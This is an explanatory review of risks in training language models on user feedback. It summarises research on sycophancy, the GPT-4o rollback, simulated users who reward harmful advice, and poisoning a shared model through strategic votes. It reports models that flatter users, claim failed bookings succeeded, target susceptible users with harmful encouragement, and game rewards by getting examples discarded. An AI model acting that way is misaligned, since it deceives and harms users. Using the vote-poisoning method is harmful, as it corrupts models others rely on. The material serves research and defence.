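Both problems arose because the penalty for failure did not apply to one outcome. Before training, developers can list everything the model might do with a request, including asking a question, refusing, crashing and doing nothing, and work out the reward for each. During training, they can track how often each outcome occurs and what share of examples the pipeline discards. If that share rises from one version to the next, the model may have learned to behave in ways that get its examples discarded.

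Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live training because real users want their work done. That holds only if the reward captures what users want, and in the second case the fault showed up on a monitoring chart. Simpler rewards can fail in the same way. When Han and colleagues optimised a model too strongly for heart emojis, which people often use to close a conversation, it started repeating goodbyes such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

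### How each update changes the next round's data

A successful update removes the faults that were easiest to find. Suppose a log contains 600 complaints about wrong facts and 400 about taste. If the next version eliminates 500 of the factual complaints, 80% of the remaining complaints are about taste, and a filter that worked in the first round may be too lenient in the second. Wang and colleagues ran UNO for two rounds and found further improvement on most tasks. They observe that feedback may become scarcer as the model improves but is typically more informative, though their users were simulated and they give no figures for this observation. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) likewise predicts that better models will collect more useful experience with each deployment.

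People also change what they ask for. Tasks in the third version of CursorBench are more than twice as large as those in the first, because programmers now give agents bigger jobs, such as monitoring experiments. Developers therefore need new tests for current use and old ones for comparison over time.

Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work in the background for hours, so users will give feedback less often but will judge a finished result. That feedback is clearer but harder to trace to the decision that caused it, because one thumbs-down might cover hundreds of commands. For Composer 2.5, Cursor added a form of training in which written feedback on a single turn changes the model's probabilities for that turn only.

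As a model's suggestions are accepted more often, the logs also contain more of its own text. In *Echo*, Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained Tencent's code completion model on the code left in the file after the programmer had moved on. Over five months, the acceptance rate rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. By the end, the model was writing 38.3% of the code in these sessions. Much of the final code may therefore be earlier suggestions that nobody changed, and training on them mostly reinforces what the model already writes rather than correcting it. Dong and colleagues add that final code can be a quick workaround the programmer meant to replace.

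They also had to limit the share of examples in which the model should make no suggestion. With 50,000 examples, one of these for every ten others worked best. A larger share made the model make suggestions too rarely, and larger datasets needed an even smaller share.

### Forgetting over many rounds

Few experiments run long enough to show slow damage. Kongsilp's longest experiment lasted a simulated year. Five assistants chose their own training examples after reading the user's reaction, and their average score rose from about 15 to 52 in the first week. The average fell back to 15 by day 14 and ended the year at 5. One assistant that trained on true outcomes scored 61 on the last day. Lower learning rates and fresh adapters did not stop the decline in shorter runs.

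Accurate labels didn't always prevent a decline either. The four assistants that had stayed close to the true-outcome results for two weeks fell from 53–60 on day 14 to 9–22 on day 60, although at most 10% of their training examples were failures. They learned from about two examples a day, compared with 20 for the assistants trained on true outcomes. Kongsilp leaves the cause open and suggests testing whether the shortage of examples was responsible by training on true outcomes with the same two examples a day.

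Correct examples can also be skewed towards some skills. In a customer-service test, about three quarters of a model's verified successes came from airline tasks. Over 30 days, its airline score rose from 28% to 35%, while its score on telephone support, which it never practised, fell from 32% to 10%. The test had only three runs, but the risk is general, because a model that trains on its successes gets the most training on what it already does well. Balancing the examples across skills is an obvious remedy, but Kongsilp did not test it.

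These models had at most 1.7 billion parameters. Results from Meta's 70-billion-parameter character model are more reassuring, as most benchmark scores held steady or improved from version 2 to version 7. Version 7 still scored lower than the Llama model it started from, by 17.5 points on a hard mathematics test and 19.4 on a programming test, although Meta had mixed general training data into every version. Most of this loss seems to have come from specialising the model for social chat, and each further round seems to have added little.

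## When training for user approval goes wrong

An update can raise approval ratings and still leave users worse off. If a model agrees with a user's mistake, the user may well press thumbs-up. Training on many such votes encourages *sycophancy*, which means telling users what pleases them even when it is inaccurate or against their interests.

### Why approval and benefit differ

Suppose a user writes, "Maya missed three meetings, so I'm telling her she's unreliable. That's fair, right?" The calendar shows that two of the invitations went to an old address. The assistant can point this out, or it can agree that Maya is unreliable.

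A user who gets the second answer has no reason to object, because they don't know about the address. They also vote within minutes, before Maya has replied to the accusation. And people like being told they are right. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites an analysis of Anthropic's preference data in which matching the user's views was one of the best predictors of which response people preferred. Both people and reward models sometimes chose a convincing sycophantic response over a correct one.

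Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, suspect but have not tested that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the response. That person holds any misconception the prompt expresses, while an independent annotator may not share it. If they are right, thumbs-up data from users should be more biased than annotators' choices.

### How a small bonus changes the model

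Suppose developers give each answer about Maya a score for quality and a score for approval, which is the chance of a thumbs-up. The correct answer has a quality of 0.8 and an approval of 0.6. The flattering one has 0.5 and 0.8. The reward combines the two scores, with a weight w on approval:

$$r = (1-w)\cdot\text{quality} + w\cdot\text{approval}$$

| Weight on approval | Correct answer | Flattering answer |
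|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.76 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| 0.7 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

The flattering answer scores higher once w, the weight on approval, exceeds 0.6. This happens even if the quality scores stay the same, because raising the weight on approval lowers the weight on quality by the same amount.

At w = 0.7 the flattering answer scores only 0.05 higher than the correct one, but training can turn that small difference into a large change in behaviour. With the usual drift penalty, the best policy weights each answer's original probability by exp(r/β). A model that originally gave the flattering answer 20% of the time and the correct one 80% would flatter 40% of the time at β = 0.05 and 97% at β = 0.01.

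Shapira and colleagues prove a general version of this. Let p be the share of responses that agreed with the user's false belief before training. Then

$$p_{\text{after}} - p = \frac{p\,(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}$$

where m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) over agreeing responses, m₀ is the same average over responses that correct the user, and Z is the average over all responses. Agreement grows only if m₁ is larger than m₀. The factor p(1 − p) is close to 0 if the original model almost never agrees with a particular false belief, so questions on which it already gives both kinds of answer carry the most risk.

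Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. Picking the highest-scoring of several responses made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the rest. Optimisation strengthens whichever tendency the reward already has, so optimising for a reward that favours corrections would reduce sycophancy.

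### Votes on real conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used a language model to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for those that might distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's own moral judgments, or lead to actions at odds with the user's values. The most common severe risk, distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations.

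The researchers then looked at more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three harms got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. But conversations with signs that a user had acted on the advice and regretted it got a far lower share than average. Some of these users had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had written, and then wrote things like "it wasn't me". Conversations in which users had adopted a false belief still got a higher share than average, and most of those users expressed no regret.

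Votes can therefore reflect harm that users notice, but they reward harm that goes unnoticed. The data can't show how the same people would have rated a franker answer. Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses. Using it to choose the best of up to 32 responses didn't change the rate of harmful ones much, so the model neither shared the bias of the raw votes nor corrected it.

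### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) is the company's fullest account of what happened.

The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, along with changes to memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback had likely amplified the shift. This resembles the example above, in which approval gains weight at the expense of quality. But OpenAI's account includes no reward weights and no comparison with a version that lacked the thumbs reward, so it is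 unclear how much of the problem came from the votes.

OpenAI's offline tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in A/B tests liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because of the positive results, despite the testers' unease, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The A/B tests were a poor check on the thumbs reward because they also relied on votes, users' preferences and usage patterns, so a model that had learned to please users would do well on them.

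By Sunday, 27 April, OpenAI could see a problem with the model's behavior. That night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation), and the next day it started a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

According to a *New York Times* investigation, summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, the version had won its A/B test because users came back more often, and the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had warned that it was too sycophantic. OpenAI says that its hands-on testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more worried about tone and style. In both accounts, usage numbers outweighed the testers' judgment.

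### What laboratories have changed since

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process. It also committed to blocking a release over issues such as deception or personality problems, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the A/B results looked good.

For its next major model, OpenAI also added a sycophancy score for each response to the training reward (*GPT-5 System Card*, 2025). On a fixed set of test conversations, the score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's fast model and 0.040 for its reasoning model. A model can become good at a test that resembles its training reward, so the results from real traffic are more convincing. In early A/B tests, sycophantic responses were less common than with GPT-4o, by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users.

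OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* covers an October 2025 update developed with more than 170 mental health experts. It reports 65–80% fewer responses that fell short of the desired behaviour in sensitive conversations. OpenAI also added a test for emotional reliance. In September 2026, OpenAI described an alignment test that GPT-6 Astra had to pass before employees could use it. OpenAI presented this test as a way to secure the development of a model with strong hacking abilities, not as a check for flattery.

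In the Anthropic ratings data that Sharma and colleagues studied, the share of conversations with a moderate or severe risk rose between late 2024 and late 2025, though it stayed below 10%. They couldn't tell whether this was because the models, the users or the kinds of people who leave ratings had changed.

### Simulated users who reward bad advice

An experiment from before the GPT-4o incident showed how much further the problem could go. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on votes from simulated users. In each round the model talked to the users, other language models decided how the users would react, and KTO trained the model on the best- and worst-rated conversations. The simulations covered four situations:

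| Situation | What users rewarded | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Support for a harmful wish, such as using drugs | To encourage the wish |
| Booking a ticket with a broken tool | Hearing nothing about an error | To claim that the booking had worked, or to talk the user out of it |
| Advice on trying something harmful | A pleasant experience soon afterwards | To leave out the risks |
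| Political questions | Agreement | To agree with extreme views |

The original model had been through safety training and rarely behaved this way, yet harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds.

At first every simulated user rewarded bad advice, which is unrealistic for the therapy chats. Williams and colleagues therefore made most of those users reward sound advice and only a few reward harmful encouragement. Each user had a short description hinting at their group. Even when only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to give it to them and behaved well with everyone else. It could tell the groups apart, so it could please the 2% without losing any approval from the other 98%.

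Two kinds of mitigation gave mixed results. Mixing in ordinary safety data barely reduced the harmful behaviour, even when that data made up 75% of the training data. Using GPT-4o-mini to discard harmful conversations before training often helped. One version of this filter judged conversations by written principles and another rated harm on a five-point scale, but no version was clearly best. In the booking task, filtering stopped the model from lying about successful bookings, but the model then learned to steer users away from booking at all, which is harder to notice.

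Williams and colleagues also ran standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. The scores often barely changed, even for models trained entirely on susceptible users, and with 2% susceptible users the difference disappeared. The test questions didn't contain the cues that triggered the behaviour. Mixing in safety data improved the test scores without fixing the behaviour, so a developer who relied on these tests would have thought the safety data had worked.

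### When the model can't tell users apart

The model in that experiment had a description of each user. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) later found a different failure when the model doesn't know what a user privately wants, as is true of many assistants. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, they trained Qwen2.5-7B to comfort simulated users, with the user's final mood as the reward. In the standard version of this training environment, 24.6% of users privately want to hear that they did nothing wrong. The researchers varied that share from 0% to 50%.

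They then tested the model on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers had judged half of the posters to be at fault. The model *endorsed* a poster if it told them they weren't in the wrong and named no fault. The original model endorsed 34% of the at-fault posters. Training without validation-seekers left this rate almost unchanged, and each ten-percentage-point increase in the share of validation-seekers raised it by three to four points.

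A rise like this could mean that the model had become worse at recognising fault or that it had become readier to agree. To separate the two, Zhang and colleagues used measures from signal-detection theory:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(H) + z(F)\,]$$

H is the share of not-at-fault posters whom the model endorses, F is the share of at-fault posters it endorses, and z converts a share into its position on a normal curve. A higher d′ means that the model distinguishes the groups better, and a lower c means that it endorses everyone more readily. The original model had H = 0.61 and F = 0.34, so d′ was about 0.69 and c about 0.07. Raising the share of validation-seekers from 0% to 50% made the model endorse both groups more readily, though it could still tell them apart. The change lowered c by 0.46 and raised d′ by 0.12, which corresponds to endorsing about 79% of the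 not-at-fault posters and 50% of the at-fault ones.

Asking for honesty made little difference. Endorsement rose by 11 points for at-fault posters who asked the model to tell them if they were wrong, and by 13 points for those who didn't.

When the model could see each user's goal during training, it targeted users much as in the earlier experiment. It endorsed at least 96% of the posters who wanted validation, whether or not they were at fault, and endorsed other at-fault posters less often than before training. This suggests that an assistant that remembers its users could come to flatter some of them heavily instead of flattering everyone slightly. OpenAI has seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but has no evidence that it does so broadly.

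Standard tests also missed this shift. On one sycophancy benchmark, the trained Qwen models scored within about four points of the original, while their endorsement of at-fault posters rose by 6 to 25 points. Another test counted warm replies as validation even when they named the poster's fault. Zhang and colleagues also checked six released models that other groups had trained for empathy. When at-fault posters asked for honesty, five of the six endorsed them more often than their base models did. This comparison can't identify the cause because the released models differ from their base models in many ways. The controlled experiments are better suited to isolating the cause, but they used small models and simulated users.

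### Steering a model through votes

Sycophancy can arise without bad intent, but a user could also vote strategically. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether someone with an ordinary account could change a shared model. The simulated attacker could only write prompts and vote on the model's responses. The attacker prompted the model so that it sometimes produced a chosen false statement, then voted for the responses that contained it.

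With 200 such votes among 2,000 training examples, a 7-billion-parameter model chose a false claim about an invented animal over the truth as much as 65% of the time in a two-option question, up from 5%. Its score on a general knowledge test stayed about the same, so a routine check wouldn't have revealed the change.

Adding honest feedback did little to offset the malicious votes. In a similar test with false financial news, the model chose the false option 34% of the time before training and 73% of the time after training with 100 malicious votes among 10,000 ordinary examples. Hillel and colleagues conclude that the number of malicious votes matters more than their share. They suggest that these votes all change the model in the same direction, while the ordinary feedback is about other things and doesn't counteract the change.

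The attack was weaker when the model answered in its own words. The model produced insecure code in 60% of its solutions, but invented facts and false news seldom appeared in its open answers. Even when 5,000 of the 10,000 examples were malicious, only 16% of those answers contained the false content. With DPO instead of KTO, the figures for the invented animal were 11% in the two-option test and 5% in open answers. This effect is much smaller than with KTO, although the paper calls the two comparable. The experiments used small open-weight models without the safeguards a company might have.

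Hillel and colleagues tested no defence apart from this dilution. Other researchers are working on defences, mostly for annotator data. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, estimate how much each piece of feedback affects a reward model and use these estimates to detect common biases among labellers. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proposes a training method for cases where people misreport their preferences to steer the final model. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) adapts DPO to withstand a limited number of reversed labels, and notes that there has been little work on defending against deliberate attacks when models are trained on logged preferences.

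### Waiting for the outcome

OpenAI's first response to the GPT-4o incident included a plan to give long-term satisfaction more weight. The Claude ratings support the idea to some extent, since approval was lower where users had come to regret what they did. But measuring satisfaction later doesn't help if the user never discovers the mistake.

A company that replaced votes with return visits as its training signal might get much the same bias more slowly. According to the *New York Times* report, the sycophantic version of GPT-4o did better on return visits. Han and colleagues found that approval and return visits are correlated at Meta too. When the share of a new user's responses that got a heart was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. Williams and colleagues also raise the concern that a model rewarded for satisfaction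 over a longer period has more opportunity to influence the user, but their attempts to train over longer conversations were too unstable to test this.

Training on outcomes that don't depend on the user's opinion avoids these problems. A developer can check whether a booking exists, and Kongsilp's results with simulated customers show how much better that is than relying on the customer's thanks. There is no similar record to check for the accusation against Maya.

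### Limiting the weight on approval

The best evidence on this remedy comes from Meta's live tests of training on heart emojis. Han and colleagues trained three versions of an assistant with the same weights on helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3), varying only the weight on predicted hearts.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts from users | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
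|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | — | — | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The lower weight avoided most of the loss in helpfulness and the repeated goodbyes. But both versions trained on hearts still asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version trained without them. The 9.7% gain is also uncertain. Its confidence interval runs from about 0.7% to 18.7%, and would be wider if the calculation accounted for some users sending many prompts.

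The experiment supports choosing the weight by testing several values, but it didn't measure sycophancy. Han and colleagues mention that their model for predicting hearts was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones, so even a low weight could reward false answers that users like. They suggest counting hearts only for responses that already score well on helpfulness, but they haven't tried this.

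### Tests that can block a release

A sycophancy test might have stopped the GPT-4o update if OpenAI had required one. But in the simulated experiments, several standard tests would have approved models that had clearly become worse. The Reddit posts were a better test because they came from people who were right as well as people who were wrong, and included requests for honesty. To detect behaviour that targets particular users, Williams and colleagues recommend inspecting conversations like those in the training data, which only the developer can do.

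Developers can also include the test in the reward. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty for agreeing with false beliefs that would stop training from increasing such agreement, but they haven't trained a model this way. The penalty requires a program that can recognise both the false belief and the agreement, and a model may learn to exploit that program's mistakes. OpenAI took a related approach when it used a sycophancy score in training GPT-5. The drop in sycophancy with real users is the strongest published result for any of these remedies, although OpenAI also changed much else between the two models.

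### Filters and caps

Filtering by written principles has weaker support. In the 2024 experiments, it reduced several harmful behaviours but made one of them subtler. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, was small by current standards, and a stronger one would probably catch more. At Meta, Han and colleagues used a lightweight safety classifier to try to remove votes that penalised justified refusals, but the bias fell only slightly, and they relied on a separate safety reward instead.

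None of these studies tested a cap on how much any one user can contribute. The findings on malicious votes suggest it would help, because the attack depends on the number of votes. If each account could contribute five votes to a training batch, an attacker would need 20 accounts to place 100. That makes an attack harder but not impossible, so developers would also have to look for groups of accounts that vote alike. A cap can't correct a bias that many users share. If a quarter of users want to hear that they did nothing wrong, limiting each person to one vote still leaves them with a quarter of the votes.
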